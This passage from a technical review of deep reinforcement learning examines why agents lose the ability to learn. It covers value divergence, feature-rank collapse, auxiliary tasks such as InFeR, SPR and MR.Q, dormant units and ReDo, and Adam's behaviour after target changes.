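Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a network can fit its targets perfectly and still have the wrong values for every state-action pair in its buffer whenever the buffer lacks a pair that the policy would reach from a stored one. A network whose values are inaccurate on data it has seen may therefore still be overfitting.

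The training loss is better evidence against overfitting. An overfitted network should have a low loss on its training data, but on humanoid-run the loss became very large as the values diverged. Even this evidence needs some care, because inflated values also inflate the squared error.

A defender of the primacy bias can also reply that the original definition was broad, since Nikishin and colleagues stated that the bias has several causes. They also reported value divergence in a DrQ run on walker-stand, where the estimates failed to return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps and resets solved the problem. Value divergence could then be one way in which too much training on too little early data harms the agent. But under this defence, the primacy bias describes when the damage starts without specifying what the damage is. The defence also does not fit the runs on humanoid-run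 that diverged late.

The two priming experiments also differed in severity. Nikishin and colleagues primed their agent on 100 transitions of a harder task, quadruped-run, while the new experiment used 1,000 transitions of Finger-spin. Recovery on Finger-spin therefore does not show that the quadruped agent would have recovered with more time.

Some failures look more like ordinary overfitting. On Atari, Nikishin and colleagues saw low training losses and large weights in SPR at high replay ratios, and suggested that these might be symptoms of overfitting. Li and colleagues' fish-swim experiments are stronger evidence, because their SAC agents already normalised the last layer's features and performance still fell as the replay ratio rose. The gap between the values of the policy's actions and those of stored actions stayed much the same, so growing overestimation of unseen actions does not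 explain the fall. That gap was also a poor guide for choosing among regularisers during training, with an average rank of 4.96 out of seven, far behind held-out TD error.

### Wrong values without divergence

Normalised networks can still assign wrong values to unseen actions. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) call this misgeneralisation in *MAD-TD*. It differs from overfitting because the actions come from a different source than the training data. The replay buffer holds actions taken by older policies, and the current policy may prefer actions that those policies never took.

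To measure the difference, they trained TD3 on dog-walk with a normalised network and set aside 5% of the transitions. They computed the error on these transitions, then reset the simulator to the same states, let the current policy choose the actions, and computed the error again. The error was higher on held-out transitions than on training data, as overfitting would predict, but it was higher still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 16. The values did not diverge permanently, but severe early overestimation took a long time to fade.

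The remedy replaces 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the environment. The model starts from a stored state and predicts the result of the action the agent's current policy prefers. On the dog tasks, performance improved or held steady with these transitions as the replay ratio rose, but stagnated or fell without them. When the model used random actions instead, performance dropped close to the level without model data. The benefit therefore came from correcting the values of the policy's own actions, not just from having more data.

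With this correction, resets barely improved the agent. Voelcker and colleagues report no strong evidence of primacy bias or loss of plasticity in their Control Suite experiments. They say Atari may be different, since its agents learn from images, often with rare rewards. They also do not rule out loss of plasticity once the value estimates are sound.

### How often values diverge

Network and batch size strongly affect the risk of divergence. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately made SAC unstable by using hidden layers of 2,048 units, batches of 2,048 and no normalisation. They classed a run as diverged and stopped it when its value loss exceeded 100 million or the magnitude of its average value estimate exceeded 1 million.

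| Task | Hidden units per layer | Replay ratio | Steps | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,048 | 4 | 80,000 | 31 of 64 |
| Ant | 2,048 | 4 | 80,000 | 11 of 32 |
| Walker2d | 2,048 | 16 | 30,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Walker2d | 256 (batches of 256) | 16 | 40,000 | 0 of 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,048 | 16 | 60,000 | 0 of 7 |

Value estimates did not diverge on Walker2d with networks of the usual size. They can diverge on other tasks, as Hussing and colleagues found with layers of 256 units.

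At a replay ratio of 4, early growth in the value estimates predicted divergence. Bu and colleagues measured this growth up to step 15,000, when the estimates in runs that later diverged were typically still less than a hundredth of their final level. When two runs were compared, the one with faster growth diverged first 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. The share of dormant units predicted divergence no better than chance. The fall in rank after learning began predicted it about as well as the growth did, so these runs do not distinguish between the two as predictors.

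Avoiding divergence was not enough for good performance. No Ant run at this ratio reached a positive return, not even the 21 that did not diverge. On Walker2d, early growth was almost unrelated to a run's best return. Layer normalisation, which gives the values within each layer a common mean and spread, prevented divergence in all 32 Walker2d runs that used it. But in pairs where neither the normalised nor the plain agent diverged, the normalised agent ended with about a third of the plain agent's return.

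### Adding noise to separate the two failures

Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked both plasticity and the largest value estimates in their experiments with noisy data. Value divergence was the dominant failure when plain SAC collapsed on quadruped-run under the strongest observation noise. On humanoid-walk, the same noise caused no comparable overestimation, and the loss of plasticity was often mild, so something else must have made the task hard as well. They conclude that value divergence is catastrophic, while loss of plasticity and overfitting to early samples tend to lower performance gradually.

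Bordne and Biedenkapp treat value divergence as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss, because earlier work found that networks lose plasticity especially fast when they train on targets far from zero. Both explanations could therefore apply to the same run, with diverging value estimates causing the agent to lose its ability to learn.

Their comparison of remedies suggests that preventing divergence does not fully protect plasticity. Averaged over the three tasks, resets alone did best at every level of observation noise, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets lowered the score.

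The plasticity measurements suggest a reason. On the two harder tasks, with the strongest noise and a replay ratio of 4, agents with resets alone eventually stopped losing plasticity between resets, while agents that also used layer normalisation kept losing it after every reset. Bordne and Biedenkapp infer that layer normalisation mainly prevents the values from diverging and allows some plasticity loss, while resets protect against both. They describe the result as somewhat surprising and do not identify what in layer normalisation causes the continuing loss. When they added noise to the actions instead of the observations, the ranking of the two reset methods reversed, and the advantage of resets over plain SAC no longer grew with the noise.

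## The view that reward alone is too weak a signal, and the case for auxiliary tasks

Value estimates can impair learning by staying at zero as well as by exploding. Before an agent finds its first reward, a network that outputs zero for every state fits all its targets perfectly, so the loss gives it no reason to learn features that distinguish states. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning can even drive the features towards zero in this situation, which slows learning once the agent finds a reward. If they are right, the agent needs auxiliary tasks, which provide a training signal for the features however rare the reward is.

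### How zero reward shrinks the features

The argument rests on a simplified model from Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*. Let Φ be a matrix with one row of features per state, w the last layer's weights, and P the probabilities of moving from one state to another under a fixed policy. With no reward, gradient descent on the TD error changes the features at the rate

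dΦ/dt = −(I − γP) Φ w wᵀ

The factor wwᵀ means that a single output changes the features only along the direction w. Now suppose the network has a great many outputs, which all predict the same values but have their own random weights, and suppose those weights never change. Averaged over the outputs, wwᵀ becomes the identity matrix, which leaves

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP) Φ

An eigenvector of P is a pattern of numbers across the states that one step of the environment multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue L. The part of the features that lies along this pattern decays at the rate 1 − γL, so after time t it has shrunk to e^(−(1 − γL)t) of its original size. With a discount of 0.99, the rate is 0.01 for L = 1 and 0.505 for L = 0.5, about fifty times faster. If the two patterns are perpendicular and both start with a scaled singular value of 1, the two measures of rank change as follows:

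| Time | Part with L = 1 | Part with L = 0.5 | Effective rank | Feature rank (threshold 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern with L = 1 has the same value in every state, because averaging a constant over the possible next states gives the same constant. The features therefore lose the differences between states first and then shrink as a whole. Effective rank stops falling at 1, so only feature rank measures the shrinking that follows.

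The uneven decay can also be useful. The patterns that decay slowest, those with eigenvalues near 1, vary smoothly along the agent's path, so TD learning temporarily gives the network information about which states lead to which. Lyle and Rowland show that Monte Carlo training doesn't provide this information, because it moves the value estimates straight to their targets.

Real networks don't necessarily collapse, because their last layer also learns. If the last layer's weights reach zero before the features do, wwᵀ vanishes and the features stop changing. With few outputs, training also pushes the features towards zero in only a few directions. Collapse should therefore be worst in agents with many outputs, such as QR-DQN, when every output must learn to predict zero. ReLUs make collapse more likely, since an update can easily switch off a unit permanently if its outputs are small.

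### Feature rank in games with rare rewards

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, whereas in Pong every rally ends in a point for one side. Lyle and colleagues measured the feature rank of QR-DQN, Double DQN (a version of DQN that overestimates action values less), and Double DQN with an auxiliary task based on random rewards on these games. Feature rank was higher where the game or the auxiliary task supplied a denser signal. It fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, and QR-DQN's rank collapsed the most, as the model predicts. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with random rewards kept a higher rank and also scored more.

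In games with frequent rewards, feature rank often rose early in training, presumably because the network had to separate similar-looking screens with different values. Later training seems to push the rank down instead. Rainbow's feature rank declined in most of the 57 Atari games after the first 10 million frames, even though the agent had more varied states to learn from, which should have increased it.

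The claim that an adequate rank is necessary but not sufficient comes mainly from games where Rainbow plays worse than a human. In these games, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while agents with a high rank tended to do better, though not always. Causation could also run the other way, because an agent that finds rewards gets richer targets, which raise its rank. In one run on a version of Pong without negative rewards, the agent made no progress until its features had recovered from collapse. That order of events fits the claim, but a single run is weak evidence for it.

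### InFeR as a test of the claim

Preventing the collapse directly is a better test. InFeR, the remedy that Lyle and colleagues also tried on changing targets, adds ten linear outputs g₁ to g₁₀ on top of the features and trains them with the extra loss

sum over i of ( g_i(x; θ) − 100 · g_i(x; θ₀) )²

where θ₀ holds the network's starting weights. If one of these outputs began at 0.02 for one state and −0.01 for another, its targets are 2 and −1. A network with all-zero features gives both states the same output, so it cannot fit these targets. The extra loss therefore works against collapse even when the agent never sees a reward.

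InFeR's average gain for Rainbow over the 57 Atari games came mostly from games where Rainbow had played far below human level. The most striking result was in Montezuma's Revenge, where Double DQN never scored without InFeR. With InFeR, it overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, although it explores only by taking occasional random actions and Rainbow has a better exploration method. Poor exploration therefore can't be the only reason agents fail at this game.

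InFeR significantly improved Double DQN only in games with sparse rewards. It raised Rainbow's feature rank in most games. In Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, Rainbow did not learn consistently with or without InFeR, apparently for reasons other than a collapse in feature rank.

Lyle and colleagues tested whether InFeR helped just by keeping some random features available for the last layer to use. They attached the features of a separate random network to Rainbow's own, and the agent did no better than plain Rainbow, so InFeR must work by changing how the earlier layers train. This explanation also fits the slowdowns that InFeR caused in games such as Asteroids, since they mostly disappeared in wider networks.

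### What different tasks teach the features

InFeR preserves whatever a random network happened to compute. Most auxiliary tasks aim for features that describe the environment:

| Task | What the network predicts | Features it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | The next reward | Signs that a reward is near |
| Reconstruction | The current or next observation | Everything visible, relevant or not |
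| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two observations | Things the agent can affect |
| Contrastive learning | Which of many images is an altered copy of a given one | Whatever distinguishes one scene from another |
| Self-prediction | The network's own features for later states | Whatever helps to predict later features |
| Random cumulants | Returns under made-up rewards | Where the policy leads in the long run |

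Reward prediction is attractive because it trains the features for the agent's real task, as *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) notes. Jaderberg and colleagues used it in their UNREAL agent, alongside tasks based on the screen's pixels. But *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds it most useful when rewards are not sparse. If the agent has never found a reward, the correct prediction is zero everywhere, so the task has the same weakness as TD learning. Tasks based on observations avoid this problem because the screen keeps changing. *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also avoids the problem by having the agent predict how close it is to the end of an episode.

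The best-known contrastive method is CURL, which alters images at random and trains the network to match altered copies of the same image. Its success is weak evidence for the contrastive task, because follow-up experiments suggested that most of the benefit came from altering the images, according to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020).

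### Random rewards

A cumulant is any signal that an agent adds up over time in the way it adds up rewards. With random cumulants, the agent invents many random reward functions and learns to predict the return for each. In the simplified model, this adds a term to the equation for the features:

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP) Φ + Z

Each column of Z is a different random reward function. The features stop changing when the two terms cancel, at Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹ Z, where each feature is the value function for one column of Z. The features do not shrink to zero even if the game itself gives no reward.

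In the same model, if many outputs all predict the value of a single true reward, every feature becomes a multiple of the same value function, so the feature matrix has rank one. These features can represent the current values but not the new ones that arise when the policy improves, which is the problem Dabney and colleagues raised.

Lyle and Rowland tested this on a small chain of states. They improved a policy step by step and measured how well four features computed from one policy could fit the value functions of the other policies. Features derived from random cumulants generally did better than random features, although the fit got worse as the policies became more different.

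On Atari, Double DQN with random cumulants generally did well in the two games with sparse rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and a version of Pong without negative rewards. The researchers were surprised that it also improved performance in games with dense rewards, though learning was unstable in Seaquest. In their later work on capacity loss, however, random cumulants could hold an agent back in complex games with dense rewards, presumably because the invented rewards interfered with the real one.

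Adding more tasks does not always add information. In the same model, predicting values for several discounts or several policies has the same effect as training on their average. The tasks shape the features separately only if their last-layer weights start out in separate subspaces.

### Why self-prediction need not collapse

Schwarzer and colleagues' method, SPR, is the agent that Nikishin and colleagues later improved with resets. It turns the current screen into features, and a small transition model uses these and the agent's next action to predict the features of the next screen. The model then repeats this from its own prediction, up to five steps ahead. The loss is low when the predicted features point in the same direction as the actual ones, which a target encoder computes. This encoder can be a slowly updated copy of the network, and no gradient flows through it.

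SPR reached a median score of 0.415 on Atari 100k, 55% above the previous best, though the median comes from ten runs per game, too few to be reliable by Agarwal and colleagues' standard. Without image augmentation, SPR roughly matched the previous best, so self-prediction seems to help by itself. The later gains from resets show that the auxiliary task did not prevent all the damage.

It is puzzling that the method works at all. A network that gives every state the same features can predict its future features perfectly, so a complete collapse would minimise the loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training can avoid this solution. In their model a matrix F predicts the next state's features from the current ones, with the error

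E = ΦF − PΦ

They assume that F is always the best predictor for the current features, and that no gradient flows through the target PΦ. When states are equally likely, a best least-squares fit leaves an error perpendicular to the features, so ΦᵀE = 0. Gradient descent changes the features at a rate proportional to −EFᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives

Φᵀ (dΦ/dt) ∝ −ΦᵀE Fᵀ = 0

so ΦᵀΦ never changes. This matrix determines the singular values of Φ, which means that effective rank and feature rank both stay where they started. The features can rotate, but they can't shrink or merge.

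Both assumptions matter. When Tang and colleagues let the gradient flow through the target or added noise to the predictor, the features began to align with one another on 100 randomly generated environments. In practical agents, the predictor is smaller than the encoder and so learns faster, which satisfies the condition on the predictor only roughly.

If P is symmetric, the features tend to rotate towards the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, though they can get stuck before reaching them. These are largely the patterns that decay most slowly under TD learning without reward, but self-prediction preserves their size. The guarantee holds only for a linear network and a fixed policy. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) points out that self-prediction remains hard to train in deep networks because the features appear on both sides of the loss.

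### When auxiliary tasks hurt

An auxiliary task can make an agent learn features that are irrelevant to the reward. Reconstructing the screen, for example, requires features for a moving background even if it has no effect on the reward. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compares reconstruction with self-prediction in linear networks. Reconstruction generally gives better features for an unknown reward when the auxiliary loss alone trains them, but self-prediction helps more when combined with TD learning.

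Part of the difference comes from how observations represent the state. If the observations are re-encoded without losing information, self-prediction and TD learning can still converge to the same features for each state, but reconstruction generally converges to different ones. Voelcker and colleagues tested their predictions on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The results matched the theory only in part, with surprising deviations in some games.

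*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses self-prediction in an agent that, like PPO, learns only from recent data. Self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and its effect varied more than that of the agent's other components. The paper's conjecture is that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when the reward is uninformative. This fits the view that auxiliary tasks make up for a weak reward, and it implies that they help less where the reward is informative.

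### Data augmentation as a rival remedy

Data augmentation, such as randomly shifting each image by a few pixels, also helps agents that learn from images, but it adds no prediction task. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared it with resets, using the agent DrQ-v2 on the Control Suite. Resets helped markedly when there was no augmentation, but helped slightly or did harm when added to it. Augmentation alone beat resets alone, and on the Cheetah Run task it also beat weight decay, layer normalisation, CReLUs, and shrink and perturb.

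Ma and colleagues tested whether augmentation works by improving what the network extracts from images. They replaced the image encoder with one already trained on photographs and kept its weights fixed, and augmentation still made a large difference. They also took an agent trained for a million steps without augmentation and restored plasticity separately in its policy network and its value network. Restoring it in the value network improved performance significantly, and they conclude that this network, rather than the image encoder, is the bottleneck.

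This is evidence against the idea that these agents fail because reward is too weak to train an image encoder. It does not rule out a problem with the features in the last hidden layer, which belong to the value network and come after the encoder. The experiments also provide little evidence about sparse rewards, since tasks such as Cheetah Run reward speed at every step.

Turning augmentation off after the value network had recovered did no harm, but turning it on late did not rescue an agent that had already lost its plasticity. However, augmentation did help an agent recover from heavy priming, in which it made 100,000 updates on 2,000 transitions, so early damage is not always permanent.

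Ma and colleagues used the pattern to set the replay ratio. Their agent starts at a ratio of 0.5 and moves to 2 once the share of active units in the value network stops changing much. On Quadruped Run, the agent scored 784, compared with 579 at a constant 0.5, 417 at a constant 2, and 511 at a ratio of 2 with resets. On Cheetah Run, it did no better than resets, with scores of 880 and 885.

### Training the features without the value loss

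*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) takes the case for auxiliary tasks furthest. The encoder in its agent, MR.Q, learns only to predict rewards, the next state's features, and the end of the episode. A separate value network learns by TD from the encoder's output, without passing gradients back to the encoder.

Features that predict rewards and their own future also suffice for values. Let z be the features of a state-action pair, and suppose that z · w_r gives the expected reward and zW the expected features of the next pair. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

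Q = z · w_r + γ zW · w_r + γ² zW² · w_r + … = z · ( w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + … )

The expression in brackets is a fixed list of weights, so the value is a weighted sum of the features. If the predictions are slightly wrong, the error in the value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted sum of the prediction errors, or 100 times that sum when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Collapse is again a danger, because if every reward is zero, all-zero features predict both the rewards and the next features perfectly. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore take the next state's features from a target encoder and predict features that do not depend on the next action. With these changes, values are no longer guaranteed to be weighted sums of the features, so the value network has hidden layers of its own.

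The table shows the average change in score when one part of the design is changed at a time. Changes for Gym (five simulated bodies) are in multiples of TD3's score, those for the Control Suite are fractions of the maximum score, and those for Atari are human-normalised.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control Suite, state variables | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder through the value loss instead | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
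| Remove the target encoder | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Use a linear value function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |

Auxiliary losses clearly help MR.Q. But without the target encoder, it did worse on three of the four benchmarks than an agent with no auxiliary losses, so a badly designed prediction task can be worse than none. More importantly, TD learning still trains the value network's own layers, including the last hidden layer. MR.Q therefore gives TD learning a better input but still uses it to train the final features.

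Using the same hyperparameters in 118 environments, MR.Q had the best results on both versions of the Control Suite. On Atari it beat DQN, Rainbow and PPO but lost to DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and has 40 times as many parameters. Fujimoto and colleagues say MR.Q is not equipped for tasks where exploration is hard. Better features alone cannot lead an agent to a reward it has never found.

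In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on up to 200 tasks at once. It learned faster than Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model, though both ended with similar scores on the full set. MR.Q's performance kept improving as the replay ratio rose. In a separate test on single tasks, adding predictive features to PPO helped at all four network sizes on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

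MR.Q was compared with a version of TD3 that has no encoder to explain the gains. Covering 95% of the variance in MR.Q's features took 89 directions on one group of tasks and 66 on another, but only 21 and 15 for the TD3 baseline. The baseline also had many more dormant units in its value network and a higher value loss.

The gap in rank is hard to interpret because the measurement seems to compare MR.Q's learned features with the baseline's raw input. The baseline feeds the state and a 512-number encoding of the task's instructions directly into its networks. The groups contained 12 and 6 tasks, so if each task has one instruction, the encoding takes at most 12 or 6 different values and adds few directions, however well the network trains. The dormant units are better evidence of damage, although removing the encoder changes the network's design as well as its training signal. Despite its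 low rank, the baseline matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where the researchers compared them.

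## Which change inside the network is the cause?

A network that has stopped learning usually differs from a fresh one in several ways at once. Its features may have a lower rank, more of its units may be dormant, its weights may be larger, and its loss may react differently to small changes in the weights. Researchers have blamed the failure on each of these. A real cause should appear before learning slows down, and reversing it should help the network learn again. The link should also hold in other tasks and networks, unless the change is harmful only under particular conditions.

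### Rank and performance can come apart

In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre and colleagues tested the link between effective rank and performance on a much larger scale than Kumar and colleagues had, mainly by training DQN on fixed Atari datasets. They began with a narrow sweep that covered one algorithm, batches of 32 transitions and a few learning rates. In this sweep, agents that ended training with a higher rank tended to score higher. When the researchers added other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with a collapsed rank played as well as the best agents in the narrow sweep, while some with a high rank played badly.

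Feature rank falls, rises and can fall again during a single run. It first drops within a handful of updates, sometimes below 10, while the agent learns simple behaviour. This early collapse does no harm. The rank then rises and levels off as the agent learns to play well. If training continues long enough, the rank may collapse again, often to 1, and the agent's performance often collapses too.

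A low final rank can therefore mean that an agent has hardly begun to learn or that it has broken down. After a million updates, agents with very low learning rates were still in the early phase and agents with very high ones had reached the late collapse, so both had low ranks. The phase an agent reaches also depends on the data. On Ice Hockey, where most of the data come from near-random play, DQN never got past the early phase, but on Ms. Pac-Man it went through all three phases.

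The link between rank and score was strongest in networks with ReLUs. On Gravitar, ReLU agents with an above-median rank outscored the other ReLU agents by 1.15 on the normalised scale. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1, the gap was only 0.19. On Asterix, the gap was 0.09 with ReLU and 0.01 with tanh. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final rank by about 67, more than any other change Gulcehre and colleagues measured, but did not produce a comparable improvement in play.

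Other ways of raising the rank did not improve performance either. A heavy weight on the contrastive loss from CURL prevented rank collapse but made the agents play worse, while a moderate weight changed neither rank nor performance much. Networks trained only to copy the actions in the dataset had a much higher rank than DQN but scored lower. In another experiment, the researchers trained an online agent for 50 million frames, then split it into two copies. One copy stopped learning but kept collecting data, and the other learned from that data. When the learning copy trained on Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose but its score fell.

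These experiments show that raising the rank is not enough to improve an agent. They don't show that a severe collapse is harmless, because tanh units, CURL and Monte Carlo returns all change much besides the rank. Gulcehre and colleagues trace both the low rank and the poor play in the late phase to dead units, ReLUs that output zero for every input. A dead unit adds nothing to the feature matrix, so if 480 of 512 units are dead, the rank cannot exceed 32. At the end of training, the number of dead units and the rank were strongly correlated. In the harmless early phase, the rank was low although few units had died.

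Gulcehre and colleagues also used each measure to choose among learning rates without testing the agents in the game. They scored each choice by its regret, which grows with the gap between the chosen agent and the best one. After 2 million updates, choosing the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, and choosing the fewest dead units gave 0.45. After 20 million updates the order had reversed, with 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. By then rank had collapsed at most learning rates, so it no longer separated good agents from bad ones.

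### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader definition that includes units with some remaining activity. Each unit gets the score

score = (average size of the unit's output) / (average of that quantity over all units in the layer)

and counts as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four units whose outputs have average sizes of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1, so these numbers are also the scores, and with τ = 0.1 only the last unit is dormant. Like effective rank, the scores do not change if all the outputs shrink together.

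The share of dormant units rose steadily while DQN trained. To find the reason, Sokar and colleagues compared four kinds of training:

| Training | Do the targets change? | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fixed labels | No | Decrease |
| CIFAR-10 with labels reshuffled from time to time | Yes | Increase, with a jump at each reshuffle |
| DQN on a fixed Atari dataset | Yes | Increase |
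| A fixed Atari dataset with fixed random targets | No | Decrease |

The inputs came from a fixed dataset in all four cases, so changing inputs are not necessary for dormancy. In both pairs, dormancy depended on whether the targets changed. The experiments don't show whether changing inputs add to the problem, because none of them changed the inputs alone.

Once a unit became dormant, it usually stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues confirmed this by deleting dormant units as they appeared during training, which made no difference to the agent's performance. Dormancy may still hurt performance, because the experiment compared an agent that had useless units with one that had lost them, not with one whose units all worked.

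Another test comes closer to answering that question. The researchers took a DQN network that had trained at a replay ratio of 1 and contained many dormant units, then trained it to reproduce the outputs of a DQN agent that played well. A freshly initialised network improved steadily on this task, but the old network got worse and even more of its units became dormant. The old network had therefore lost plasticity, but dormancy may not have been the reason, because its weights also differed from fresh ones in many other ways.

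Their remedy, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), brings the units back into use. At regular intervals it does the following:

1. It computes the score of every unit in every layer.
2. It draws new incoming weights, from the original distribution, for each unit with a score of at most τ.
3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero.

Continual backpropagation restarts units in the same way but chooses them by their utility. Sokar and colleagues found that this worked no better than choosing them by activation. A restarted unit's outgoing weights are zero at first, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights until gradient descent has changed the outgoing ones.

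On 17 Atari games, plain DQN's performance collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, whereas DQN with ReDo improved. ReDo also helped at high replay ratios when DQN used three-step returns or a deeper residual network, and when added to a version of DrQ on Atari 100k. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo outperformed resets and weight decay. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced dormancy and improved DQN's scores, but by less than ReDo did.

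Recycling randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, made performance collapse, but this is a weak control because it destroys units the agent depends on. Deleting dormant units is a better comparison. It had no effect, while replacing them with fresh units helped, so the benefit must come from the fresh units. But fresh units might help any agent, even one with no dormant units. The best threshold, τ = 0.1, is some evidence of this broader effect, because it worked better than τ = 0, which replaces only completely silent units.

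Dormancy does not always go with poor learning. In the unstable SAC runs of Bu and colleagues, dormancy predicted value divergence no better than chance. In *Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhiqiang He, 2026), PPO networks with ReLUs had more dormant units than PPO networks with no activation function, but learned faster. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a network without activation functions can compute only linear functions, but it shows that a network can work well with many dormant units. Some of these units may respond only to features that the task doesn't require.

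A unit's gradient may be a better guide than its activation to whether the unit can still learn. He's paper argues that the two measures are equivalent, and proves that under certain conditions a unit is completely dormant exactly when it has no gradient. But the gradient in the proof describes how the unit's output changes with its input, whereas training depends on how the output changes with the weights. A tanh unit with incoming weights of zero outputs zero for every input, so it is dormant, yet gradient descent can still change its weights. For ReLUs the difference rarely matters, since a ReLU that is off for every state passes no gradient to its weights. In the last hidden layer of He's PPO networks, the dormant units and the units without gradient were largely the same.

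### How a change of target can disable units

The jumps in dormancy when Sokar and colleagues reshuffled the labels suggest that much of the damage happens just after the targets change. In their 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues traced this to the Adam optimiser's slow reaction to a jump in the gradients, which Hussing and colleagues also suspect of speeding up value divergence. Leaving out minor corrections, Adam changes each weight by

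step = α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m and v are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual settings, each update keeps 90% of the old m but 99.9% of the old v.

A network that fits its targets well has tiny gradients, and a sudden change of targets makes them jump. Until v catches up with m, the steps are too large. Suppose the old gradients were negligible, the new gradient is constant, and ε is too small to matter. As multiples of α, the steps are then:

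| Updates since the jump | Keeping 99.9% of v | Keeping 90% of v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

To show the effect, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then drew new labels and continued training. With its default settings, Adam soon diverged and left most of the ReLUs saturated. Updating v faster and using a larger ε prevented this. DQN implementations often use a fairly large ε, which suggests that practitioners had already found more stable values by trial and error.

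Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, looked more closely at what happens just after the labels change. At first the network mainly erases its old predictions, and an update to a first-layer unit tends to push its preactivation (the weighted sum fed into the activation function) in the same direction for every image. A few large updates can then push a ReLU unit's preactivation below zero for every image, and the unit dies. Later, as the network learns the new labels, the updates vary more between images and some units recover.

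Abrupt changes do more harm than gradual ones. Lyle and colleagues changed between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at a time, making smaller changes more often so that every network saw the same total number of new labels. Changing 1% at a time hardly affected learning, while changing all the labels at once did the most damage. An agent that copies its weights to the target network at long intervals might therefore be more likely to lose plasticity than one whose target network updates gradually, though the experiment did not test this.

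The Adam mechanism has the most direct support of the candidates. The large steps come just before the units die, and changing the optimiser's settings prevents the damage. But networks can lose plasticity without this mechanism. In the 2023 study, networks often lost plasticity when few units were saturated, and Dohare and colleagues' PPO agent, which controlled a simulated ant, still declined after they improved Adam's settings.

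### A test on 128 agents

Lyle and colleagues also checked whether any simple measurement tracked plasticity across tasks. They turned image classification on CIFAR-10 and MNIST into a reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent sees an image, chooses one of ten actions, and receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the image's class. In one variant the images had random labels, and in another only one class earned a reward.

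The researchers trained 128 DQN agents with different tasks, optimisers and random seeds. Every 5,000 steps they copied each agent's network and measured how well the copy could fit ten new random functions. They also recorded the rank of the features, the rank and overall size of the weights, and the number of inactive units.

All four measurements correlated weakly with plasticity, and each correlation was positive in some tasks and negative in others. Larger weights went with a greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 but a slightly smaller loss on MNIST. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign of the correlation depended on the reward. Lyle and colleagues reason that a cause should correlate consistently with its effect, so a measurement whose correlation changes sign cannot be the cause.

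If several changes in the network harm learning, one of them can be a cause even though its correlation with performance changes sign between tasks. Suppose large weights slow learning and dead units stop it. Dead units pass back no gradient, so the weights of a network full of them stop growing. The networks with the largest weights then learn worst in a task where no units die, but in a task where many do, the networks with the smallest weights may learn worst because they have the most dead units. The correlation between weight size and performance changes sign, even though large weights slow learning in both tasks.

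Lyle and colleagues themselves made this point about weight size in 2024. The results from the 128 agents therefore show that none of these measurements explains every case. Each could still contribute to some failures, and researchers would have to change it directly to find out which ones.

### Large targets, linear units and growing weights

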